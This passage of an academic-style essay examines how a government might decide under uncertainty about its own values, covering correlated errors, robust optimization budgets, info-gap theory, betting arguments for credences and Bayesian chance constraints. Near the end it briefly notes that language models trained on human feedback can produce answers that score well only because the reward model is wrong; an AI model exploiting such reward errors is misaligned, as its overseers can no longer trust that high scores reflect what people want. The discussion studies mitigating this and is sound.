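The comparison with random inputs seems closest when one value function is correct but unknown. Even then, if we accept a 1% probability that the policy commits a violation without asking where the number comes from, it has different consequences over many decisions than the factory's probability does.

Suppose the factory makes a plan for each of 1,000 days, each plan has a 1% probability of failing, and the machine hours vary independently from day to day. The factory should expect about ten failures, and the chance of having between 3 and 20 is more than 99%.

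The government also chooses 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of failing, but the same value function determines whether each one is acceptable. If all the policies do well on the same considerations, they may all fail on the same value functions. If they do, there is a 1% chance that every policy fails and a 99% chance that none does.

| | Independent inputs | Same value function, same failures |
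|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Probability of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Probability that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but the government will never see ten failures. The factory can pay for its ten bad days out of the earnings from the other 990. If the government is wrong, it has no successful policies to make up for the failures. TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains that in engineering systems, positive dependence between components raises the probability that all of them fail together.

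Sharing a value function has a less extreme effect when policies fail on different value functions. Suppose the government has 100 policies, each with a 1% probability of violation, and no two of them fail on the same value function. The probabilities add up to 100%, so exactly one policy fails whichever value function is correct. The less varied a government's policies are, the less it resembles this example. A government that always favours economic growth over the environment will be much closer to the right-hand column of the table.

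When citizens disagree, each person likewise judges every policy by the same values. If each of 1,000 policies is unacceptable to 1% of a million people, most people might object to about ten policies, with few objecting to many more. Or the same 10,000 people could object to all 1,000. The 1% figure for a single policy is the same in both cases.

Engineers have faced the same problem. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that analysts may overlook this dependence if they misclassify the uncertainty.

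A calculation in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) helps show where the dependence comes from. A structure's strength is random, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and so is its load, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the structure has about a 0.27% probability of failing, so an engineer would expect about three failures among 1,000 such structures. But the engineer has only an estimate of the mean strength. If the true mean is 40, every structure has about a 3.2% probability of failing, and the engineer should expect about 32 failures. One early collapse is therefore evidence that the other structures are also weaker than expected.

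In this example, strengths and loads still vary from one structure to the next, so most structures survive even if the engineer is wrong about the mean. The government's policies don't vary in this way, because only the value function is uncertain.

Beliefs about different quantities can also be wrong together. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, consider a safety system with two software channels, either of which can prevent an accident. An assessor is 95% confident that the first channel fails in fewer than one in 100,000 emergencies, and 95% confident that the second channel, which may be perfect, has less than a 1% probability of being imperfect. If these two beliefs were independent, the chance that both are mistaken would be 0.25%, and the probability of system failure would be at most about 0.3%. Littlewood and Povyakalo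 think an assessor's beliefs are unlikely to be independent. Without that assumption, the bound rises to about 5%, because a single misjudgment could cause both mistakes. Similarly, if the cases for two policies rely on the same judgment about future people, an error in that judgment could undermine both.

### Are engineering inputs any different?

The contrast with engineering is weaker than it has seemed so far, because many engineering coefficients are also fixed numbers that aren't drawn from any distribution. For example, Bertsimas and Sim modelled the coefficients of PILOT4 as random only because of how precise they looked. According to a report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, almost all the input parameters of the risk model it examines are deterministic. This makes it hard to judge which uncertainties to treat as random, and the report mentions a view that the choice is unimportant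 if it doesn't affect the conclusions relevant to the decision.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define "aleatory" and "epistemic" by what the modeller expects to be able to learn, so these terms don't settle the matter either. Chabridon (2020) takes this to mean that the distinction is more the analyst's choice than a fact about nature. By these definitions, uncertainty about values would count as aleatory if nobody saw a way to reduce it, even though no random process produces it.

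Subjectivists go further and deny that any parameter needs a frequency. The statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that there are no objective probabilities, and preferred to treat probabilities as credences. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* describes the Bayesian school as claiming that a single probability distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin. On this view, a distribution can model uncertainty about the weight given to quiet streets just as it can model uncertainty about the strength of a beam.

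Hennig agrees with de Finetti that frequentist models are idealizations, but points out that a probability model of someone's uncertainty is an idealization too. In Hennig's approach, a statistician temporarily thinks about a situation as if a repeatable random process had produced it, without claiming that one did. The statistician can do this even for a situation that can occur only once. A government could therefore imagine repeated draws of its value function without being mistaken about what probability is.

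But Hennig adds that such a model is harder to justify, because nobody can check a single-case probability against data. The assumption of independence is especially difficult to test. Hennig notes that data alone can never rule out a model in which the first observation is random and determines all the later ones, so a statistician has to reject it using knowledge of the subject. In the factory, this is easy, since Monday's machine hours don't determine Tuesday's. But for 1,000 decisions made with one value function, knowledge of the subject supports the model in which the first observation determines the rest.

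Hennig also gives the example of a well-known analysis of homeopathy that combined eight studies with several thousand patients in total. Hennig argues that the effective sample size for estimating the overall effect was eight, because the model gave each study its own random effect. By the same reasoning, 1,000 policies that share a value function provide a sample of one value function.

### What observation could reveal

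Much of the contrast with engineering is therefore a matter of degree, but engineers do have ways to connect a fixed constant with frequencies. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability in frequentist terms as the long-run proportion of systems that meet a requirement when many enter service with different loads, dimensions and materials. A particular beam has only one strength, but it belongs to a large class of beams, and engineers can test some of the others to destruction. Even for coefficients like PILOT4's, someone could in principle collect similar planning data, measure the true quantities later and record how far the original figures were off. If the errors were symmetric and unrelated to each other, that would be a good reason to use the bound for the next problem of the same type.

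Nobody can compile this record for a correct but unknown value function. The government can compare its current weights with earlier ones or with other people's, but not with the true weights. The results of a policy don't reveal the true weights either. After ten years the government may observe that the streets are quieter, that incomes have fallen slightly and that the orchid has survived, all as predicted, but it would observe the same things whether the policy's true score was 224 or 199. The government may change its weights after seeing the results, and the new weights may be better, but it would need a reason to think so, since people's values can also change for the worse.

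This problem is much smaller if citizens disagree but each has definite weights, because the government can ask people what they value. If preferences are incomplete, there are no true weights to observe. The council that values a kilometre of river at between 3 and 8 healthy years has no exact rate within that range. If it settled on 5 next year, it would be making a new decision rather than discovering a rate it already had.

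## What does the budget guarantee with no probability at all?

A robust decision satisfies its constraint whenever the deviations stay within the budget, whatever caused them. The guarantee doesn't require the deviations to be random draws, because it follows from adding up the damage they could do.

For the policy with 100 weights, take Γ = 24, so that the policy needs a nominal total of 224. It then passes if up to 24 weights are wrong by their full margin and the rest are right, if 48 are off by half their margin, or if all 100 are off by 24% of it. This holds whether the errors are independent or all come from one mistake about future people. But the guarantee applies only if the errors add up to no more than 24 full margins, and it gives no reason to think they will.

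### Computing the protection

Let dⱼ be the number of points that the policy loses if weight j moves all the way to its harmful end, and let zⱼ be the share of that move that takes place. The reserve, which Bertsimas and Sim call the protection function, is the answer to a small linear problem:

maximize d₁z₁ + … + dₙzₙ, subject to z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

The d's depend on the policy, so a planner who is still choosing the policy has one optimization problem nested inside another. Linear programming offers a way out, because every linear problem has a partner, its dual, that reaches the same number from the other side. Here the dual is

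minimize Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ, subject to p + qⱼ ≥ dⱼ, p ≥ 0 and qⱼ ≥ 0.

Any p and q's that meet these conditions give a large enough reserve. Since dⱼ is at most p + qⱼ, all deviations within the budget satisfy

Σ dⱼzⱼ ≤ p Σ zⱼ + Σ qⱼzⱼ ≤ Γp + Σ qⱼ.

The smallest reserve found this way equals the worst possible damage. The planner can therefore replace the nested problem with ordinary linear constraints and let the computer choose p and the q's together with the policy. When all 100 weights are worth one point, the solution is p = 1 with every q at zero, and the reserve is 24.

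Now suppose ten of the weights can each take 4 points from the policy and the other 90 can each take two-thirds of a point. Full protection still subtracts 100 points. With Γ = 24, the worst case uses all ten large deviations and 14 small ones, which subtracts 49.3 points. In the dual, p is 2/3 and q is 10/3 for each of the ten weights with large deviations, which gives the same total.

The number p is the rate at which the reserve grows with the budget. If the errors exceed the budget but each weight stays in its interval, then by the same inequality a total deviation of D causes a loss at most p(D − Γ) larger than the reserve. If 30 of these weights are completely wrong, the policy falls at most 4 points short.

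### Sets built from a person's choices

The guarantee takes the intervals as given. Preference robust optimization constructs a set of value functions from what a person says or does. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) describes it as doing for tastes what robust optimization does for beliefs about the world.

Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, developed the approach for a person whose utility function is only partly known. The analyst asks the person to choose between pairs of lotteries. If the person prefers A to B, the utility function must give A at least as high an expected value as B, which is a linear inequality. The analyst may add general assumptions, such as aversion to risk. The recommended decision z then solves

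maximize over z the minimum, over all u in U, of E[u(outcome of z)],

where U contains the utility functions that fit all the answers and assumptions. The expectation covers uncertain outcomes, such as the return on an investment. There is no probability distribution over U.

According to Liu and colleagues, Armbruster and Delage considered it risky to fit a single utility function to a few answers and ignore other plausible functions nearby. With a set of functions, each further answer can only rule some out, so the worst case improves or stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, extend the method to outcomes with several attributes. They want the set to contain the true utility function "with high likelihood", but the worst-case calculation doesn't use that likelihood.

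The worst case depends on how the planner scales the value functions. The city council's clinic is worth 30 healthy years and its river project is worth at least 18, so the worst-case rule picks the clinic. If the planner measures value in kilometres of river instead, the river project is always worth 6 and the clinic could be worth as little as 3.75 (at 8 healthy years per kilometre), so the same rule picks the river project.

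Wu, Zhang and colleagues follow the usual practice of giving the worst combination of outcomes a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This scale makes the calculation definite, but it is a convention. A constraint doesn't depend on the scale if it compares a project with a fixed benchmark under each value function separately. For example, at any given exchange rate, the council gets the same answer about whether the river project is worth 25 healthy years, whichever unit it uses.

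### Allowing for wrong answers

People also contradict themselves. If one answer conflicts with the others, the set of utility functions that fit them all may be empty. *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) deals with this by capping the number of wrong answers, much as Γ caps the total deviation.

Their questionnaire shows the respondent two options at a time, described by their features, and asks which is better. The method assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and it uses the earlier answers to choose questions that will narrow down the weights quickly. Suppose the respondent prefers option aᵢ to option bᵢ in question i. The weights w should then satisfy w·(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0, where the left-hand side is the difference in value between the two options. A binary variable φᵢ, which can only be 0 or 1, makes it possible to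 flip this answer. Apart from a small margin that separates preference from indifference, the constraints are

w·(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ −Mφᵢ and w·(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ M(1 − φᵢ),

where M is larger than any possible difference in value. When φᵢ is 0, the first constraint is the original answer and the second has no effect. When φᵢ is 1, the first has no effect and the second makes bᵢ the better option. With N questions, a last constraint limits the flipped answers to a share γ:

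φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N ≤ γN.

The set therefore contains every list of weights that contradicts at most γN of the answers. Suppose the council gives four answers about its exchange rate r:

- It prefers 5 kilometres of river to 20 healthy years, so r is at least 4.
- It prefers 4 kilometres to 18 healthy years, so r is at least 4.5.
- It prefers 30 healthy years to 5 kilometres, so r is at most 6.
- It prefers 3 kilometres to 21 healthy years, so r is at least 7.

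No rate fits all four answers. What remains possible depends on the cap:

| Answers that may be wrong | Possible rates | Worst-case value of the river project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | undefined |
| 1 | 4.5 to 6, and 7 to 8 | 27 |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | 18 |

If the council requires 25 healthy years, the project passes with a cap of one wrong answer and fails with a cap of two. The guarantee again has no probability in it. If the council's true rate contradicts at most one of its answers, the project is worth at least 27. (A measured rate of wrong answers could justify a particular cap, but that would bring back a frequency.)

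Bertsimas and O'Hair choose the decision with the best worst case over this set. The set can consist of many separate pieces, one for each combination of flips. With 20 questions and a cap of 10%, there are 211 combinations, although some may be impossible. Integer optimization can search them without listing each one.

They also propose a less cautious version for people who find the single worst case too pessimistic. It draws a large uniform sample of weights from the set and scores each decision by its average value over the worst part of the sample, such as the worst 10%. This average is called conditional value at risk in finance. With a cap of two wrong answers, the worst tenth of the council's rates runs from 4 to 4.4. The river project is worth an average of 25.2 healthy years over that range, so it passes.

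Because the sample is uniform, this verdict depends on the unit, as the percentage of failing value functions did earlier. If the council samples uniformly in kilometres per healthy year instead, the average over the worst tenth is 24.6 and the project fails. The plain worst case gives the same verdict in both units.

### Choosing a size without a probability

Someone still has to choose Γ or the cap on wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also consider a ball of utility functions around a nominal one, and someone has to choose its radius too.

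One option is to choose how many errors a decision should survive. A government could require its policies to survive mistakes about any 24 weights, just as the council could allow for any one wrong answer. This rule is easy to state and check, but it is harder to explain why the number should be 24 rather than 15 or 40.

A planner can also compare the cost of each level of protection. Suppose three policies have nominal totals of 212, 230 and 260, and cost $1 billion, $1.2 billion and $3 billion. If each of the 100 weights is worth one point, the cheapest policy is enough for a budget up to 12, the next for a budget up to 30, and the most expensive for a budget up to 60. Many people would stop at 30, because going from 12 to 30 adds only $200 million, while going from 30 to 60 adds $1.8 billion. Sometimes the choice of budget matters little because even full protection sacrifices little.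 In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem, full protection reduced the value of the load by only 5.5%, and a planner who distrusted every probability might accept that loss.

Or the planner can fix the target and look for the largest set over which a decision still meets it. Ben-Haim (2010) defends this approach under the name of info-gap decision theory, which is meant for situations where nobody knows how wrong the best estimate might be. It uses a family of nested sets U(α) around the best estimate, with α as the size. The robustness of a decision q is

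α̂(q) = max { α ≥ 0 : R(q, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α) },

where R(q, u) is the reward if the uncertain input turns out to be u, and r_c is the lowest acceptable reward. Ben-Haim prefers the decision with the greatest robustness. With Γ as the size and 100 one-point weights, a policy's robustness is the amount by which its nominal total exceeds 200.

Work on robust satisficing also starts from a target. As *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) explains, the planner supplies an acceptable cost and the optimization determines the size of the set. In some versions, the planner instead minimizes a decision's fragility, the factor k in a rule of the form

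shortfall from the target ≤ k × deviation from the best estimate.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes this rule for errors in a probability distribution. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to deviations of the uncertain quantity itself, which suits value functions better. The target can't be arbitrarily ambitious, but *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) gives conditions under which a solution exists for every cost target above the best cost under the original estimates.

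The most robust decision can differ from the least fragile one. Suppose each of 100 weights affects a housing policy by one point, but only 40 of them affect a parks policy, also by one point each.

| | Housing policy | Parks policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal total | 224 | 220 |
| Largest budget with a total of at least 200 | 24 | 20 |
| Fragility at a target of 200 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Worst total with a budget of 60 | 164 | 180 |
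| Worst total with full protection | 124 | 180 |

Info-gap theory favours the housing policy because only larger errors would push it below 200. The parks policy is less fragile, though, because it cannot fall more than 20 points short of 200.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

Sniedovich (2007) argued in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that info-gap theory is a special case of the maximin rule, although its proponents presented the theory as radically different from earlier decision theories. The maximin rule, which Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, picks the option with the best worst case. The proof treats the size α as part of the decision. A planner who picks policy q and size α receives α points if the policy is acceptable throughout U(α), and zero otherwise. Maximizing the worst-case payoff of this game gives the info-gap answer.

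Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis is local. The robustness of a decision depends only on values up to the first failure, so it stays the same however far the real uncertainty extends beyond that point. If the best estimate is poor, as it must be under severe uncertainty, the true value may be far from the region the analysis covers.

In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a value of at least 10. If the best estimates of the assets' values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice puts 60% in the first asset and tolerates errors up to a distance of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice splits the money equally and tolerates errors up to 14.1. An investor who doesn't trust either pair of estimates has no reason to prefer one portfolio to the other. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich also equates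 the robustness measure with the radius of stability, an older measure of how far a system can move from its nominal state and still meet a requirement.

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap and maximin planners can make different choices. Suppose the government believes the total deviation could be as large as 60. Neither policy in the table is then certain to reach 200. A maximin planner picks the parks policy, because its worst total is 180 and the housing policy's is 164. An info-gap planner picks the housing policy, because it reaches 200 over a larger range of errors. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer could still describe this choice as maximin by supposing the planner believed the range of errors was smaller, but objects that planners can't adjust their own beliefs to make the worst case acceptable.

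The two positions on maximin are compatible because the planner chooses the size of the set in Sniedovich's proof, whereas the size is fixed in advance in Ben-Haim's comparison.

Ben-Haim answers the locality objection by saying that the nested sets keep growing, usually without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to one region. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because the sets beyond the first failure don't affect a decision's robustness. The housing policy would still score 24 even if larger errors could take its total down to minus a million.

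Ben-Haim also cites theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a more robust decision is more likely to succeed. Those conditions don't hold for the two policies. If a separate fair coin flip set each weight to one end of its interval, the housing policy would fail about 0.6% of the time and the parks policy about 0.03%, even though the housing policy is more robust.

For a value function whose weights all have intervals, locality is less of a problem than in Sniedovich's example. The budget can't exceed 100, so the government can see that a robustness of 24 covers about a quarter of the possible deviation, and it can look up the worst total beyond that. It still has to decide whether a quarter is enough. Ben-Haim calls "how robust is robust enough" a value judgment, so a government that uses the theory to handle uncertainty about its values must make a further value judgment to apply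 the theory.

### What counts as one error

All these methods measure errors in units that depend on how the government divides its values into weights. In the earlier policy example, errors in ten large weights can each lower the policy's score by up to 4 points, and errors in the other 90 can each lower it by up to two-thirds of a point. With Γ = 10, the reserve is 40 points, enough to cover errors in all ten large weights.

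Suppose the government splits one of the ten large weights, life expectancy, into separate weights for people under 50 and people over 50, each worth 2 points. Ten units of budget now cover nine 4-point errors and one 2-point error, so the reserve falls to 38. But a government that is wrong about life expectancy for both age groups, and about the other nine large weights, still loses 40 points. A policy that just met the new requirement would end up with 198 and fail, even though the same budget covered that loss before the split. If the government splits all ten weights this way, the reserve falls to 20.

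The cost curve changes too. Before the splits, its slope is 4 points per unit of budget up to Γ = 10 and two-thirds of a point after that, so 10 looks like a natural place to stop. After all ten splits, the bend is at 20. A policy with a nominal total of 240 has an info-gap robustness of 10 before the splits and 20 after them, although nobody has learned anything about values. A questionnaire has a similar weakness, since one misjudged trade-off can use up two of the allowed wrong answers if two questions cover it.

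When the government split its 100 considerations into 400, it could at least test whether the new errors were separate by checking whether they were independent. Without probability, it can't use that test, so it needs some other reason to count life expectancy as one consideration rather than two.

The widths of the intervals matter as much as their number. A full-margin error about the orchid uses as much of the budget as one about life expectancy. If the government doubles the width of all its intervals, each full error on a one-point weight takes up 2 points, so a reserve of 24 covers 12 such errors instead of 24. If an interval is too narrow, the true weight may lie outside it, where even full protection doesn't apply. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger's related point that, in info-gap theory, the choice of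 how to measure deviations is likely to affect the outcome but often goes undiscussed in the literature.

An engineer can take an interval from a manufacturer's tolerance or from repeated measurements. For values, the ends of an interval have to come from judgments, such as the council's view that a kilometre of river is worth no more than 8 healthy years. Comparisons can supply these judgments, but the council's four answers gave three different ranges, depending on how many of the answers could be wrong.

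### Constraints that must never fail

Full protection doesn't depend on how the government divides its values, as long as the parts of a weight can do the same total damage as the whole. In the example above, it requires 100 points both before and after the splits. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025), in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, recommend this kind of protection for hard constraints, which a decision must satisfy in every case. For softer constraints, they would use a budget or an ellipsoid sized by a probability.

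Their example is a plan for distributing renewable power over two periods, with a forecast supply of 2 units in each. Some of the deliveries adjust to the actual supply. The adjustable plan is worth 3, compared with 2 for a fixed plan, as long as the supply stays within the uncertainty set. But if the supply in one period falls by more than 1 unit, a planned delivery becomes negative, which is impossible. A shortage of power is less serious, because the planner can buy expensive imports from the grid. Zhu and Bertsimas therefore enlarge the uncertainty set to cover every possible fall in supply, but only for the rule that deliveries can't be negative. The new plan is still worth 3.

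A government could likewise demand full protection before it lets the orchid die out, and accept a smaller budget for a bus timetable that it can change next year. Full protection requires a limit on every weight that could count against the policy. Without an upper limit on the weight of the orchid's survival, it rules out any policy with a negative result on that consideration, however well the policy does on the others.

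The advice on softer constraints is harder to apply to the government's case. Zhu and Bertsimas's probability bounds assume a known distribution or independent deviations with mean zero, and the government has neither for its weights. A backup can also make up for violations of their soft constraints. The energy planner notices a shortage and buys imports, but a government whose policy falls short under the correct value function may never find out that it needs to compensate.

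## Can degrees of belief replace frequencies?

A government with no record of how often its weights are wrong may still have opinions about them. An official might think the orchid's true weight is as likely to be above its nominal value as below it. This opinion is a credence, and it makes sense even though the weight is not a random draw from anything.

The derivation of the budget used only the rules of probability, and many philosophers hold that rational credences obey the same rules. If they do, the bound also applies to beliefs. Suppose an official's credences about the n scaled deviations are symmetric and independent. Then the official must also accept that

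credence(η₁ + … + ηₙ > Γ) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

The binomial bound also holds for credences. With 100 weights and Γ = 24.3, the official's credence that the policy fails must be below 1%. The policy's frequency of violation is still either 0 or 1, but the official doesn't know which, and the credence describes that uncertainty.

Using credences makes it easier to meet the assumption that errors don't lean in the harmful direction. A planner who relies on frequencies has to find out the average error, whereas an official who relies on credences can set each nominal value to the weight they expect, so the deviations have a mean of zero according to their own credences. Hoeffding's version of the exponential bound requires only this and independence.

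### Why credences have to fit together

The traditional argument that degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the rules of probability uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that de Finetti identified a person's credences with the betting odds they accept, and called the credences coherent if no set of bets at those odds is certain to lose money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

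A policy with two uncertain weights shows how the argument applies to the budget. Each weight is at one end of its interval or the other, and its harmful end lowers the score by one point. With a budget of 1, the policy fails only if both weights are at their harmful ends. The official considers the two ends equally likely, so 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the first weight is at its harmful end. The official also believes the weights are independent, so 50 cents is a fair price for a similar ticket on the second weight, even if the seller will refund the price unless the first weight is at its harmful end.

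Together, these prices imply a credence of 1/4 that the policy fails. Suppose the official nevertheless considers 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it fails. A bookmaker can sell the official that ticket, buy the refundable ticket from the official, and also buy half a ticket on the first weight. The official's gains and losses, in cents, are:

| Official's trade | Both weights harmful | Only the first harmful | First not harmful |
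|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket on failure for 40 | +60 | −40 | −40 |
| Sells the refundable ticket for 50 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Sells half a ticket on the first weight for 25 | −25 | −25 | +25 |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The official loses 15 cents whichever values are correct. If the official had priced the ticket on failure below 25 cents, the bookmaker could have made a certain profit by reversing all three trades. A larger set of bets of the same kind would guarantee a loss to someone who has independent and symmetric credences about 100 weights but gives the policy a 10% chance of failing with a budget of 24.3. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose credences obey the rules.

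The argument has well-known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the loss is certain only if someone actually places and settles the bets. The official could refuse to bet, or could meet a bookmaker who offers the same trades in reverse and end up with a certain gain. Many defenders therefore treat the loss as a sign of a deeper inconsistency. In the example, the official prices the same thing at 40 cents directly and at 25 cents through the other two tickets. A speaker at the AAP Conference (2026) set out to improve the betting argument and then show that even the better version fails.

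In the 1950s, Leonard Savage started from preferences instead. He proved that anyone whose choices between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they had a precise credence in every event and were maximizing expected utility.

Whichever argument one prefers, the restated bound only connects some of the official's opinions with others. It also works in reverse. An official who thinks that 1% is absurdly low for a policy with a nominal total of 224.3 can't keep that opinion together with independent and symmetric credences, and may decide that independence was the mistake. (Whether policies with a 1% credence of failure rarely fail is a separate matter.)

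### What it takes to believe in independence

If the official's credences about the errors are independent, learning about one error would never change the official's mind about another. Suppose a philosopher convinces the official that 99 of the 100 weights are at their harmful ends. The official must still consider the last weight as likely to be at its helpful end as at its harmful one. Most people would by then suspect that something was wrong with how the government chose its weights.

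Hennig describes the assumption more leniently. Someone who uses an independence model only has to judge that any sources of dependence are irrelevant to their purpose, and can do so without believing that the cases are independent. For a value function, those sources are clearly relevant, because the purpose is to find out how likely many errors are to point the same way.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Hennig calls exchangeability models the Bayesian counterpart of models with independent and identically distributed observations. Credences about the deviations are exchangeable if the order of the deviations doesn't matter, so that the official considers errors in weights 1, 2 and 3 exactly as likely as the same errors in weights 40, 71 and 98. Under this condition, the official can still learn about one error from another.

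De Finetti proved a theorem that describes all such beliefs when each deviation is either +1 or −1 and the sequence could go on forever. The person's credences must be the same as if every deviation had a common chance p of being +1, the deviations were independent given p, and the person was unsure what p was. In symbols, the credence that exactly h of n deviations are +1 is

∫ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ f(p) dp,

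where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and f describes how the person's credence is spread over the values of p. The theorem doesn't require an objective chance. The person only has to behave as if there were one. For the government, p could represent its tendency to choose weights that flatter its own policies.

Suppose the official has no idea what p is and spreads credence evenly from 0 to 1. The integral then equals 1/(n + 1) for every h, so with 100 weights, each number of harmful errors from 0 to 100 has a credence of 1/101. Each deviation alone is still symmetric, because the official's credence that it is +1 is 1/2. But the total exceeds 24.3 whenever at least 63 errors are harmful, which covers 38 of the 101 possible numbers. The official's credence that the policy fails is therefore 38/101, or about 38%. To bring it below 1%, the government needs a budget of at least 98, which the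 total can exceed only if all 100 errors are harmful.

The official has the same opinions about single weights as in the independent case, but would respond differently to evidence. After learning of one harmful error, this official would raise their credence that the next is harmful from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten harmful errors in a row, the credence would be 11/12.

An even spread over p may seem extreme, since it takes seriously the possibility that nearly all the errors are harmful. Suppose instead that the official's belief about p is bell-shaped and centred on 50%, with 95% confidence that p lies between 40% and 60%. (The calculation uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 50.)

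| Belief about the chance p | Credence that the total exceeds 24.3 | Budget needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0.6% | 24 |
| 95% sure that it is between 40% and 60% | about 4% | about 32 |
| Equally likely to be anything | 38% | 98 |

A fairly mild doubt raises the credence of failure more than sixfold. Adding weights doesn't help either. With 2,000 weights, the binomial budget is 105, and the official with the even spread has 47% credence that the total exceeds it. The 1% budget is 1,960, still 98% of full protection. When n is large, the independent errors around p mostly cancel, leaving the official's uncertainty about p. The official can remove a known bias by adjusting the nominal values, but not a bias whose direction they don't know.

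### Chance constraints on a posterior

Someone with a complete set of credences doesn't need the bound, because they can calculate the probability of violation directly, accounting for any dependence between the weights. Bayesian methods calculate it from a posterior, the probability distribution that results from updating earlier beliefs on the evidence.

One such method is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, define it for a planner who makes a sequence of decisions and is unsure how likely each decision is to lead to each result. The planner chooses a policy π and a guaranteed return y to

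maximize y, subject to P(return of π ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the posterior. At δ = 0 this is the worst case, and at δ = 0.5 it is the median. A planner might choose δ = 0.05.

This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Behzadian and colleagues therefore approximate it with an uncertainty set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and optimize for the worst model in the set. The result is safe but can be too cautious. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a process ends in one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and expected probabilities of 48%, 48% and 4%. At 80% confidence, the paper's uncertainty set guarantees a return of only 0.025, while its figure for applying the percentile criterion directly is 0.17 (an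 exact calculation gives about 0.15). Most of the uncertainty is about how the probability divides between the two good states, which doesn't affect the return. The set must still be large enough to cover that uncertainty, so it also includes models in which the bad state has a probability of 18%.

For the 100 weights, there is an even larger gap between the probability that the budget covers the true values and the probability that the policy passes the constraint. If a fair coin flip puts each weight at one end of its interval or the other, the deviations always total 100 units. The uncertainty set for Γ = 24.3 then never contains the true value function, although the policy passes with a probability of more than 99%. So an official who accepts a 1% risk of violating the constraint should not read it as 99% confidence that the correct values lie within the budget.

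Rewards can be uncertain as well as results. Delage and Mannor showed that the problem becomes much easier if only the rewards are uncertain and the planner's beliefs about them follow a joint normal distribution. The expected return is then a weighted sum of normal quantities, so it is normal too. In the government's case, let w̄ be the expected weights, s the policy's results, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances between the weights. The official's credence that the policy scores at least 200 is 99% or more when

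s·w̄ − 2.33 √(sᵀΣs) ≥ 200.

This is the ellipsoid's reserve with a safety factor of 2.33, extended to correlated weights. Suppose the error in each of the 100 weights has a standard deviation of half a point. The reserve is 11.6 points if the errors are uncorrelated and 38.4 if each pair has a correlation of 0.1, so dependence requires a larger reserve, but we can still calculate it.

Without normal distributions, the official can use samples. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) do this in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* for problems such as epidemic control, where the uncertain quantities are the parameters of a scientific model. They draw samples from an approximate posterior, keep enough to cover the required probability, and look for a decision that satisfies the constraints in every kept sample. Similarly, an official could draw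 1,000 value functions from their own credences and require a policy to score at least 200 on 990 of them.

Artificial intelligence researchers have applied posteriors to reward functions, which serve as value functions in that field. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. If a robot's designer never thought about lava, the written reward gives little evidence about whether lava is harmless or terrible. The planner draws several possible reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so the robot avoids the lava.

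A more recent application is training language models from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then steers the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards. Some of those answers score well only because the reward model is wrong. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single predicted reward r with a probability distribution and derive a cautious score from it:

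cautious score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula comes from imagining an adversary who changes the distribution to minimize the expected reward but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original. The number β sets the size of the penalty. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the score is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the worst case. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ − σ²/(2β).

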